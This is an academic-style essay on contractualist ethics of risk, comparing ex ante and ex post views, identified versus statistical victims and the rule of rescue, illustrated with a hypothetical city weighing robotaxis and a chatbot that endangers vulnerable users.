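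### The verdict depends on how people are grouped

The 10,000 vulnerable users have a strong complaint only if someone can describe them. If nobody knows that vulnerability matters, everyone's risk falls just as it does with the robotaxis, and the rule permits the chatbot. A more detailed description could reverse the verdict again. The city might learn, for example, that 9 of the 10 original deaths occur among 1,000 residents with an undiagnosed illness, and that the chatbot prevents 8 of those 9 by sending people to a doctor.

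| Groups the city can describe | Largest rise in anyone's risk | Largest fall in anyone's risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents together | None | 8 in a million | Allow |
| Vulnerable users; everyone else | 90 in a million | 9 in a million | Ban |
| Vulnerable users; residents with the illness; everyone else | 99 in a million | 8,000 in a million | Allow |

The chatbot cuts expected deaths from 10 to 2 in every row. Only the descriptions differ.

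The philosopher Anna Mahtani showed how general this problem is in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) and *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020). In the later paper, a doctor called Penelope is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. Penelope could give the whole dose to whoever arrives first or split it. She has no idea who will arrive first, so giving it to the first arrival has an expected value of 5 for each patient, while splitting it gives each 4. Both patients seem to do better if she doesn't split it.

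Then the receptionist calls to say that a Ms. Smith is in the foyer and a Ms. Jones is running late. These are Alice and Belinda, though Penelope doesn't know which is which. When the patients are described by surname, Ms. Smith can expect 10 from the first-come policy and Ms. Jones can expect 0, so Ms. Jones has a strong complaint. They are the same two people with the same illness, and Penelope's evidence supports both calculations.

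Mahtani argues that if Penelope used whichever description is morally relevant, choosing it would itself be a moral decision, and the principle was supposed to need only a concern for each person's prospects. She prefers to count one policy as better than another only if it is better under every way of singling people out. This is consistent, but it means the principle can rank few policies. The robotaxis probably wouldn't pass this test, because "the resident whom the switch harms most" is also a way of singling someone out, and that resident's prospects get worse. In *Names that contain multitudes* (2024), Mahtani gives policymakers more modest advice, which is to ask how else they could have described the people affected and whether a different description would change the decision.

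### Whose probabilities?

Frick measures risk by the evidence available to the person deciding. Steuwer thinks this gives ignorance too much weight. In one of his cases, a government must contain a deadly pathogen from a comet. If it uses one method, Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg. The other method will spread dust over California and kill the one resident, among 40 million, who has a certain genetic predisposition. On the government's evidence, each Californian faces a 1-in-40-million risk of death, which is trivial compared with the loss of a leg. Yet the person with the predisposition already exists, and the dust is certain to kill her. Steuwer argues that she has a full complaint, because contractualism concerns what could be justified to a person, and that doesn't depend on knowing who she is.

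He reaches the opposite verdict when chance picks the victim later. If a roulette wheel would select one Californian after the government acts, nobody is doomed beforehand and each person's complaint really is tiny, so he thinks the government may spare Bob's leg. Most people would probably find this hard to accept, since one Californian dies in both cases.

Steuwer's distinction would separate the city's two AI products. Who dies in a robotaxi crash seems to depend largely on how later events happen to be timed, as with the wheel. The chatbot's vulnerable users are more like the Californian with the predisposition, because something about them already makes its replies dangerous to them. On Steuwer's view, they can object even before there is a questionnaire to identify them.

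Under Frick's version, the company's ignorance would not fully excuse it. He allows officials to give a vaccine without identifying the children it will fail to protect, but only if finding out would cost more than they could justifiably spend. A chatbot company stores its users' conversations and could search them cheaply, so it would have little excuse for treating all its users as equally at risk. A city official without access to those records might be justified in doing so.

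### Acts with several stages

The ex ante rule also seems to allow a government to draw lots to choose a few people for harmful medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone could gain, because each person's share in the resulting cures outweighs her small chance of being chosen. Frick blocks this with the decomposition test, which requires every act in a plan to be justifiable to each person at the time of that act. Even if the draw passes, the plan fails the test because forcing a chosen person to undergo the experiment could not be justified to her at that point.

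Steuwer illustrates the decomposition test with a story from the Second World War, which its source, Anatol Rapoport, could not vouch for. Pilots at a Pacific air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their assigned missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed home, and everyone's chance of survival would have doubled. The base rejected the plan. Under the test, the order to fly cannot be justified to the chosen pilots, however good the lottery looked beforehand.

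The test also means that a company can't rely forever on an approval it received at launch. Each further month it runs the chatbot unchanged is a new act, which it has to justify to the vulnerable users once it knows who they are.

More strangely, the ex ante rule can seem to favor one of two equally deadly options just because its victims are unknown. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail in a different thousand children. A computer failure has destroyed the test results that identified the children, so officials pick a vaccine at random. Before they use it, a technician recovers the list of children it would fail. The ex ante rule now seems to require a switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still anonymous. The switch would save a thousand children and kill a different thousand, and Rüger sees nothing in its favor. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by retiring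 a model as soon as it learned whom the model endangered, and releasing an equally dangerous one whose potential victims it couldn't identify.

### Does the rule aggregate after all?

Rüger mainly objects that the ex ante rule brings back the adding-up that contractualists reject. In the example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will fire either at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which are made of heavier glass. The heavier glass will stop the bullets but shatter, permanently disfiguring each of those 25 people and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Someone else has to choose which he does, and if she refuses, all 26 will die.

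A contractualist who can see Zeta in the ordinary box will save her, because losing a life is far worse than losing half a point of well-being. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in the ordinary one. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so a contractualist who goes by expected well-being will sacrifice whoever is inside. With 19 other hostages instead of 25, she would save that person. Whether the person survives therefore depends on how many others stand to suffer a much smaller harm, which is the feature of utilitarianism that contractualism was supposed to avoid.

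Frick's reply is in effect the subtitle of his paper, "How to count the numbers without aggregating." Each hostage compares only her own prospects, and the number of boxes matters because it changes her chance of being in the fatal one. This seems right as an account of the reasoning, since nobody adds one person's pain to another's. The result is less comforting, because a woman really is in the fatal box and will die so that others avoid scars.

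Fried (2012) makes a broader version of the charge in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concluding that many contractualist principles are aggregation under a different name and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. The robotaxi example supports her first claim. When everyone faces the same risk, cutting each person's risk by 8 in a million and preventing 8 deaths among a million people are the same policy, and a utilitarian would choose it too. The ex ante rule leads to a different choice only when risks are unequal, as with the chatbot and the trapped miner.

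### One Californian or eight hundred New Yorkers

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, thinks that this distinctive advice can be absurd. In his example, 800 people chosen at random from eight million New Yorkers will die unless rescued. A rescuer can save either all 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so the rule favors Ted. Francis then changes the choice to one between saving Ted's left hand and saving the lives of a trillion people chosen at random from a quintillion. For most purposes, that case is enough to refute the ex ante rule as a complete theory of what to do.

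Frick's view is pluralist, so the ex ante rule is only one of the principles that apply. The rescuer also has reason to promote people's well-being, and 800 lives are enough to outweigh Ted's stronger complaint. Francis objects that these extra reasons would need limits of their own, since otherwise enough headaches would outweigh a death. On this objection, limits that gave the right answers about both Ted and headaches would make the ex ante rule unnecessary. Rüger adds that a theory is hard to test if its defenders appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

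Francis's objection may be too strong. Even he allows that it could matter that Ted is doomed while each New Yorker has excellent odds. The ex ante rule could still settle close cases, such as Jones against two future miners, and give way when far more lives are at stake on one side. Pluralists need to tell their critics how many expected deaths it takes to override the rule. Frick says only that some number does, and that it may be more or less than twenty.

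### What the injured are owed

After a fatal crash, the company usually pays the victim's family, as Uber did after Herzberg's death. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why it should. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when a part falls off a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths but can't benefit from the flights. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten will suffer one. Airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, which Endörfer stipulates is enough to make up for the harm, or they could pay each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more.

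Either scheme costs about $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. On the ex ante view, therefore, nobody has a reason to prefer compensating the injured, and everyone should prefer the advance payment if it rose to a dollar. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already received his dollar.

Defenders can reply that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would still persuade them, and suggests $10,000. But paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, 20,000 times as much as compensating the injured. He points out that contractualists can't object to the total, only to the burden on each payer, which might be small if enough people shared it. But even split among 100 million air travelers, it would come to $1,000 each, which many could reasonably refuse to pay.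 If both schemes had the same budget, ordinarily cautious people would prefer the one that pays the injured.

Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help a badly injured person when helping is only a small burden. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only a ride to the hospital, Jeb is still badly off. If it covers the full $500,000, the rival ex post view, which judges a risk by how the people it harms end up, could permit air travel too, and the ex ante view could no longer be defended as the more practical theory. The second result seems acceptable. The two views would agree about flying, and the decomposition test already suggests a reason for generosity, since refusing to pay Jeb is a separate act that someone has to justify to him after the accident.

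Neither reply helps much with the city's robotaxis. The switch makes every resident safer, so the ex ante rule permits it without any payment. A duty to aid the victim comes too late because, as Endörfer acknowledges, $500,000 can't make up for a death.

### Small risks of catastrophe

Some of the people who worry most about AI fear a single disaster that kills a large part of humanity. Under the ex ante rule, such a risk is judged like any other. In another of Steuwer's cases, a gas has a 1-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian and is otherwise harmless. Each resident faces the same risk as from the roulette wheel, which is certain to kill exactly one of them, so each has the same complaint. By this reasoning, a company could release an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth if it cut each person's risk of dying from disease by more than that. Many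 people would object that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths because it also ends humanity's future. The individualist restriction excludes that objection unless it belongs to some particular person.

The rule also gives little weight to preventing an unlikely catastrophe. Francis imagines a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die, while 100 Texans face certain death. Protecting New York would save 800 lives on average, but each New Yorker has only a tiny complaint, so the ex ante rule favors the Texans. Francis would protect New York. He argues that small risks of death should always be weighed against certain death, even though headaches should not be, however many there are.

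The philosopher Bob Fischer worked out the consequences for charity in a 2023 essay, "If Contractualism, Then AMF." AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. A net can noticeably improve one child's chance of surviving, whereas a project that makes human extinction slightly less likely improves each person's chances very little. A contractualist should therefore give to AMF. Fischer concluded that anyone who takes contractualism at all seriously shouldn't put all their money into preventing catastrophes, though he didn't argue that contractualism is true.

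Critics replied that the argument applies beyond mosquito nets. Suppose that Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her, and that a cure would cost $1 billion, or about $3 for each American. Spent on nets, the same money might save tens of thousands of children. But one critic put a recipient's chance of being saved by a net at roughly 0.3%, so no child's complaint is nearly as strong as Mary's. Contractualists would have to cure Mary, and the critics took this as a reason to reject the theory, at least as a guide to spending limited money.

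Fischer answered that he was comparing only the options that donors seriously consider. He also said that every moral theory has some horrible implications, which is why he prefers to consult several. Consulting several is reasonable when a theory has flaws this serious, but it makes the ex ante rule only one consideration among many.

Even that vote wouldn't always go against preventing catastrophe. Under the rule, the outcome depends on how much each person's risk would change, not on how many people are at risk. A project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, but it would lose to the nets. A project that cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would give each person a stronger claim to it than the critic's typical child has to a net. Contractualists who disagree about AI may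 therefore disagree mainly about how large the danger is and how much anyone can reduce it.

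## Judging a risk by who ends up harmed: ex post fairness

Under the ex ante rule, the people whom the city's robotaxis will kill have no complaint against the switch, because the switch lowered their risk along with everyone else's. Some contractualists instead judge a policy by what finally happens to each person. Under their ex post rule, if it is certain that someone will die, that person's complaint about dying counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Scanlon used this rule in his 1998 book but has since come to favor the ex ante view.

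### A mine in a field

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) retells a case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. After a war, a hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to hit it and suffer a serious injury. Only one villager can work the mine detector, and going out in the bad weather will give her pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury.

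Under the ex ante rule, she may stay in bed. Each laborer has a 1% chance of an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as hers. Moreau thinks this is wrong. The villager knows that one laborer will be injured and that he will suffer the whole injury, not a hundredth of it. She doesn't know his name, but that doesn't make his injury any less bad. His complaint is therefore ten times as strong as hers, and she should go out.

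The same reasoning treats statistical and identified victims alike. Suppose that rescuing Jones, the trapped miner, would use up the safety budget and that exactly two other miners would then die. Each of the three would lose his life if not saved, so their complaints are equally strong. Knowing who Jones is does not strengthen his complaint. Scanlon proposed settling such ties by choosing the option that leaves fewer people with the strongest complaint. Otherwise the second of the two miners could object that his presence had made no difference. Philosophers dispute whether a contractualist can count people in this way, but if one can, the money should go to safety. Someone who still prefers to rescue Jones is giving weight to his being identified, which the rule treats as irrelevant, so the rule's supporters regard the identified-victim effect as a bias.

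### Adam, Bill and full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the ex post approach without relying on contractualism. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, and both boys must take it. The equal medicine leaves both boys moderately impaired, unable to recognize a friend across the street. The risky medicine leaves one boy with excellent sight and the other nearly blind, and each boy has a 50% chance of either outcome. Excellent sight scores 1, the moderate impairment 0.8 and near-blindness 0.65.

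| Medicine | Child | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives both boys a higher expected score, so it is the better choice under the ex ante rule. But Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew which boy would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't know which boy that would be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it irrational to choose anything else. Their Principle of Full Information is that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now.

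A defender of the risky medicine could tell each boy that a guardian who cared only about him would have picked it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that such a guardian would be agreeing out of ignorance. Suppose the risky medicine always favored Adam, and Teresa knew this but Bill's guardian thought the odds were even. Teresa couldn't justify the medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had approved it. In the original case, Teresa doesn't know which boy the medicine will favor either, but she can still infer that one of the two guardians would object if fully informed.

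The principle doesn't require Teresa to care about the worst off. If she only added up the scores, she would prefer the risky medicine in both states (1.65 against 1.6), and the principle would require her to choose it. It also doesn't settle the choice when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, full information would favor different medicines in different states, so he could reasonably gamble. If a fair chance of good sight is valuable in itself, even to the boy who loses, Teresa has to weigh that too, and the risky medicine might be the better choice.

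Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to a 2009 decision by an American expert panel, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. For each woman, the expected harms of testing slightly outweighed the expected benefits, but more women would die early without the screening. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient shouldn't recommend a test that is likely to leave her worse off. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who fare worst. Officials might, for instance, take money from services that help every woman a little and use it to reduce false alarms until screening was worthwhile, even if this slightly worsened each woman's overall prospects.

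### Two lists of names

Suppose that next year human drivers would kill exactly 10 residents of the city and robotaxis would kill exactly 2. With full information, officials would have a list of names for each option. Everyone on a list would die if officials chose that option, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal, and Scanlon's tie-break favors saving the 10. Officials would make the same choice whatever the names were, so they should switch to robotaxis now, without knowing the names.

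The ex ante rule also favors the switch, but officials who use it would explain a death differently to the bereaved family. They can say that robotaxis were the better bet for the family's daughter. An official who uses the ex post rule has to admit that her death counts in full against the switch, and that 10 equally serious deaths counted against refusing it. Her death does not justify bringing back human drivers, because the 10 people those drivers would kill next year have complaints as strong as hers.

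If 10 and 2 are only averages, then by chance robotaxis would kill at least as many people as human drivers in about one year in a hundred. The Principle of Full Information then doesn't strictly apply, because it requires the same ranking in every possible state. Officials would need a further rule for weighing likely outcomes against unlikely ones. They might also think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, a question Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve set aside.

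The two rules can give different verdicts on the chatbot. The ex ante verdict went from "allow" to "ban" and back to "allow" as the city described its residents in more detail. The ex post rule compares 2 deaths with 10 however anyone groups the residents, so it allows the chatbot each time. It would also require the company to correct the dangerous replies if doing so saved lives at little cost. But it doesn't take into account that the chatbot made life ten times as dangerous for the vulnerable users.

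### Would the rule ban air travel?

The ex post rule has implausible implications when lives are at stake on only one side. Suppose human drivers never killed anyone, and robotaxis killed 2 residents a year but saved everyone else an hour a day. Nobody loses as much by giving up that hour as the 2 residents lose by dying, so the rule forbids robotaxis. By the same reasoning, it seems to forbid aviation and large construction projects. Steuwer adds the case of a vaccine that would spare 40 million Californians a two-month limp but has a 1-in-4-million chance of killing each of them. About ten people would die, yet an American's lifetime odds of being struck by lightning are more than 22 times as high as each person's risk from the vaccine. Most people would consider the vaccine acceptable.

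Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, argues that we should do what is best in expectation for each person. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and dealing with a group may consist of many such dealings. For example, a doctor may vaccinate one willing Californian against the limp, then another, and so on. If each of 40 million injections is permissible, it is hard to see why the whole program would be wrong.

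An ex post contractualist can reply that the vaccine was never in the interests of the people it kills, and that a fully informed guardian would have kept them away from it. Steuwer thinks this reply works if the victims have a hidden allergy, because a fully informed guardian would know about it. The reply fails if the vaccine kills through a random mutation, because even complete knowledge of each patient would not reveal whom it will kill. Steuwer thinks this difference also matters morally. Victims of the random mutation could have escaped, so they have a weaker complaint than victims with the allergy, who never had a chance, just as losing a fair lottery is easier to accept than losing a rigged one.

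Francis raises a different objection, using a lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. You can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so the ex post rule requires you to stop the lottery. But if Bill, one of the ticket holders, were the only one, you may surely prevent the broken fingers instead, much as you may drive someone with a broken finger to the hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both cases. If his complaint can outweigh the broken fingers only when millions of strangers also hold tickets, the rule doesn't treat him as a separate person, which contractualism was supposed to do.

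### Discounting by the chance that anyone dies

As one repair, Moreau proposed giving the unknown victim a full complaint only when someone is certain to be harmed. Steuwer thinks this makes too much depend on a trivial difference. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people is harmed. If there were a tiny chance that the coin would land on its edge and spare them both, the harm would no longer be certain, and the rule's verdict could change.

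A more natural approach is to discount the complaint by the chance that anyone dies. In the version Steuwer describes, we rank the residents in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. The worst-off resident, whoever that turns out to be, has a complaint equal to a death multiplied by the chance of at least one death. The second worst-off has a complaint equal to a death multiplied by the chance of at least two, and so on. In the city, the strongest complaint against robotaxis is then 86% of a death, while the strongest against human drivers is over 99.99%. This still favors the switch, but the comparison hardly depends on how many people die. If robotaxis killed 5 people a year on average, the strongest complaint against them would be 99.3% of a death, almost the same as for human drivers, who kill twice as many.

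Steuwer tests this repair on a series of cases from Otsuka's *Risking Life and Limb*, named Dust, Wheel and Guns, and adds one named Gas. The series includes the comet cases, in which a government can spare Californians only by letting Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg.

| Case | Danger to 40 million Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Kills the one person with a genetic predisposition | 100% | 1 |
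| Wheel | A random wheel picks one person to die | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate gun for each person, each with a 1-in-40-million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A single 1-in-40-million chance that everyone dies | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in Wheel as well as in Dust. Ex post contractualists who agree should also want to treat all four cases alike, because dying is just as bad for a person whether she dies alone or with millions of others. But discounting doesn't allow this, because in Gas even the worst-off Californian's complaint is discounted to one 40-millionth of a death, which is far weaker than a complaint about losing a leg.

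The government could justify protecting the Californians from the gas by adding up their 40 million tiny complaints. But the same reasoning seems to let millions of annoyed football fans outweigh the worker suffering electric shocks in the transmitter room. Treating a small risk of death as different in kind from annoyance might avoid this, but Steuwer points out that an ex ante contractualist could do the same, and would then have little reason to adopt the ex post rule. He concludes that ex post contractualists have to permit the gas, so they too will sometimes save an identified person rather than a statistical life, though less often than ex ante contractualists do.

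They also share the ex ante rule's difficulty with small risks of catastrophe. Francis notes that the usual versions of both views imply we should rescue the 100 doomed Texans instead of protecting New York.

Discounting also makes the verdict depend on who is deciding. In another of Steuwer's cases, polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that has an independent 1-in-40-million chance of killing each resident. The chance of at least one death across the state is 63%, which may be high enough to forbid the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1%, so the county might be allowed to use it. The state might have to reject a chemical that every county could approve, even though each resident would face the same risk either way. Similarly, if convenience were the only benefit of robotaxis,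 a national regulator might have to ban them even though any small town could license them.

### Counting the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen combines the two rules. On this mixed view, people complain after the outcome is known, but they can object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. If someone plays Russian roulette on another man, the man can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and to both the risk and the harm if it does.

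On the mixed view, robotaxis are the better choice for the city, even without counting the victims. Someone killed by a human driver and someone killed by a robotaxi can both complain of their deaths, which are equally bad. But the first can also complain of an annual risk of 10 in a million, compared with 2 in a million for the second, so the person killed by a human driver has the stronger complaint.

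Other cases are less favorable to the mixed view. Suikkanen wants it to permit Frick's risky vaccine, with its 0.1% chance of death, over the paralyzing one, because a child who would be paralyzed can complain both of the paralyzed leg and of having been certain to get it. This seems to count the same harm twice. On Rüger's scores, a paralyzed leg is a loss of 2 points and death a loss of 10. If each risk also counted for its expected loss, the paralyzed child's complaint would total 4 and the dead child's 10.01, so the view would still not permit the risky vaccine. To permit it, the view would have to count a risk for more than four times its expected loss. That weight is strange, because being certain to get a paralyzed leg would then be a much stronger complaint than actually having one.

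Suikkanen doesn't specify the weight. He argues that whatever the right answers to such cases are, some version of the mixed view will give them. This protects the view from counterexamples, but nobody can then use it to work out which answers are right.

To account for the trapped miners, Suikkanen also suggests that communities implicitly assure their members of help in an emergency, so Jones can complain of being abandoned as well as of dying. If there are 100 other miners, this is enough to justify the rescue. If there are a million, a policy of always rescuing first would expose everyone to serious danger throughout their lives, and that risk could justify putting safety first instead. The chatbot's vulnerable users can likewise complain of an unusually high risk, which might justify a ban, but only if someone can say which group they belong to. Meeting that condition raises the same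 difficulty with descriptions that the ex ante rule faces.

### Victims who may not exist

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that even ex post contractualists should sometimes favor the known person. In Zameska's example, you must either point a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both options have the same chance of killing one person, but Zameska says you should destroy the box.

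Contractualists consider how a principle looks from each position a person could occupy under it, which they call a standpoint. Zameska calls a standpoint definite if we know that someone occupies it, and indefinite if we don't. The person facing the revolver has a definite standpoint, while anyone who might be in the box has an indefinite one. Contractualism is about what we can justify to actual people, and if the box is empty, there is nobody inside to justify anything to. Firing the revolver would then endanger a real person without protecting anyone. If you destroy the box and someone was inside, you have at least chosen between two people with equal complaints. So only destroying the box is sure to be justifiable.

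With full information, however, the two choices look symmetrical. If the revolver and the box are independent, there are four possibilities:

| | Box empty | Person in box |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber empty | Neither choice kills anyone (25 in 36) | Only destroying the box kills (5 in 36) |
| Chamber loaded | Only firing kills (5 in 36) | Either choice kills one person (1 in 36) |

In the top-right case, destroying the box kills someone when firing would have harmed nobody. Zameska counts this as justifiable because, on this version of the ex post rule, the person facing the revolver has the full complaint of a death, however unlikely that death is and even when the chamber is empty. There is a full complaint against destroying the box only if someone is inside. Zameska's conclusion depends on this difference in treatment. Some difference may be reasonable, since a person who faces an empty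 chamber can still object to the risk, as in Suikkanen's roulette case, while an empty box contains nobody who could object. But that gives us a small extra reason to spare the person facing the revolver, not a decisive one.

The conclusion is harder to accept if the box has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, because Zameska's view still seems to favor destroying it. Zameska replies that contractualists already have trouble accounting for how many people are affected, and concedes that someone who finds this result intolerable could treat the argument as a reason to reject contractualism.

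Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little support for favoring identified people in the usual cases. Zameska says that being identified matters only as a sign that someone exists, and acknowledges that philosophers usually stipulate that the statistical deaths are certain, in which case someone will occupy the standpoint. If each of Jones's 100 colleagues has an independent 3% chance of dying, the chance that at least one will die is about 95%. All 100 also already exist, so each is more like the person facing the revolver than the possible person in the box. The same is true of the million residents whom human drivers endanger. The argument would matter more for people who may never be born.

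### When there is no fact about who was spared

Another difficulty arises if there is no fact about who would have been harmed, as may be true of vaccination and traffic. Hare (2012) considers our duties to people in this position in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*. He asks whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no particular person is worse off as a result.

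Steuwer thinks the wheel raises the same problem. If the government takes Bob's leg instead of spinning the wheel, there is no fact about whom the wheel would have killed. No one could tell Bob, even in principle, who was saved by the loss of his leg.

In Francis's paraphrase, Otsuka responds that if the wheel did kill someone, the victim would be an actual person. That seems a good reason to care about what the wheel would do, but it doesn't identify anyone to whom Bob's loss could be justified. Francis thinks the ex post view fails because of this gap, since each Californian, taken alone, has only a weak complaint.

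Indeterminacy needn't favor the identified person, however. In Steuwer's simplified version of a case by Hare, you can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and let a random coin toss decide which of two people you save. If you go north, there is no fact about which of the two would have lived. Steuwer still thinks you should go south, because going north would deprive each of the two southerners of a 50% chance of survival. Together, their complaints roughly match the northerner's, and they can add that going north distributes the chances less equally.

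Whichever policy the city adopts, the people who die under it are real, but there may be no fact about who would have died under the other policy (10 residents if the city had kept human drivers, 2 if it had switched to robotaxis). A rule that counted complaints only from determinate victims would therefore always favor the policy the city had not adopted. Steuwer rejects any such rule because whether an act is justifiable shouldn't depend on whether someone goes on to do it.

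## Rescue, concentrated risk and blame for deaths that have already happened

Some philosophers defend favoring a trapped miner over statistical lives without relying on contractualism, by appealing either to a duty of rescue or to the fairness of giving everyone a chance to live. But these arguments concern people who can still be saved, and the named victims of robotaxis and chatbots are usually dead before the public hears of them. Their deaths can still give companies and governments reasons to act, but those reasons concern responsibility for the deaths rather than rescue.

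### The rule of rescue

The rule of rescue is the duty people feel to save an identified person in danger, even when spending the money elsewhere would save more lives. The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase in 1986 to explain why expensive life-saving technology is so hard to refuse. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, quotes Jonsen's comparison of artificial hearts to the rope we throw to a drowning person. Jonsen considered the impulse morally important but "more instinctive than rational." He wrote that artificial hearts might give 25,000 people a year an extra four years of life, but that "invisible multitudes" would die of other conditions as a result.

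In the early 1990s, Oregon ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness, and the result conflicted with the rule of rescue. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* (Sinclair, 2021) reports that surgery for appendicitis, which is usually fatal without treatment, ranked just below dental caps because the surgery cost so much more. The state had to reorder the list. Patients who need kidney dialysis still get it, although the paper cites an estimate that the same budget would buy either 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health) through dialysis or 1,197 through campaigns against smoking.

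Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service should offer, says it cannot apply the rule of rescue. It normally pays up to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), but for drugs that treat very rare and severe diseases the limit is £100,000, or £300,000 if the benefit is large enough. Charlton estimates that for each QALY gained at these prices, other patients lose between 6 and 60. By 2021 NICE had assessed 13 of these drugs and recommended all of them. Charlton doubts that the rule of rescue is NICE's motive, but complains that NICE has never fully explained what else would justify the higher limits.

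People follow the rule, but Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, call it indefensible because nobody can say what "identifiable" means in a way that matters morally. We should pull a drowning stranger out of a pond, so "identifiable" can't mean that we know who someone is. It also can't mean being nearby and easy to single out, because that describes the hungry children whom residents of Calcutta pass every day, and most people regard helping them as charity, not a duty. Rulli and Millum conclude that identifiable people are those whose need is most noticeable, which is no reason to favor them.

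Sinclair reaches a similar conclusion by considering British panels that review funding requests for individual patients, some of whom attend in person. Suppose a panel pays for one patient's drug, and a week later officials adopt a general policy that denies it to a second patient with the same condition. That would plainly be unfair, because the only reason they could give the second patient is that they had met the first patient and not him.

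Sinclair still thinks the urge to rescue is partly sound. Rescue often prevents an early death, and it spares people from dying without the chance to say goodbye or settle their affairs. An extra month may therefore be worth far more to someone who had no warning, even if she is old. But people killed by human drivers also die suddenly and often young, so neither consideration is a reason to favor people killed by robotaxis over them.

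### Fair chances and concentrated risk

Suppose two patients with equal claims need the only available kidney. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin for such a good can be better than simply giving it to one person, even though only one person gets it either way. The philosopher John Broome later argued that fairness requires a random choice when people have equal claims. Żuradzki quotes Hare's objection that what matters is living, not having had a chance to live, because someone who loses the toss is no better off for having had good odds. Defenders of the coin toss can answer that the loser would have a further grievance if the doctor had just picked the other patient.

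Stefánsson argues against a second toss, even though one patient is again certain to die after the first. On his view, the first toss was a way of satisfying the two patients' claims, and its result doesn't change those claims. A mine collapse, by contrast, changes people's claims, so the trapped miner would have a special claim to help even if the miners had drawn lots for who would be underground that day.

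The philosopher Norman Daniels used similar reasoning to defend a preference for identified people. In Żuradzki's example of the five women, he would count the concentration of risk on Alice as a reason to save her, but only as a tiebreaker. If safety measures would cut the risk of death by 1.0001 percentage points for each of 100 miners, then on his view they would take priority over rescuing the trapped miner.

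Żuradzki objects that spreading chances can also count against an identified person. In another of his cases, five men will die unless you act. You can save either Anthony or one of the other four, but you don't know which of the four it would be. The second option gives four men a 25% chance each instead of saving one man for certain, so someone who wants to spread chances fairly should choose it and let Anthony die.

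Hare's own argument avoids this result. He proposes concentrating large benefits on one person and spreading harms thinly. Saving Anthony deprives each of the other four of a 25% chance of being saved, which is less bad for any of them than certain death is for Anthony. But this works only if there is no fact about which of the four you would have saved. If a gene that nobody has tested for determines which one, Hare's argument gives no reason to prefer Anthony. Żuradzki finds this distinction arbitrary. The argument would also rarely matter in practice, because Hare thinks two statistical people have a stronger claim than one identified person.

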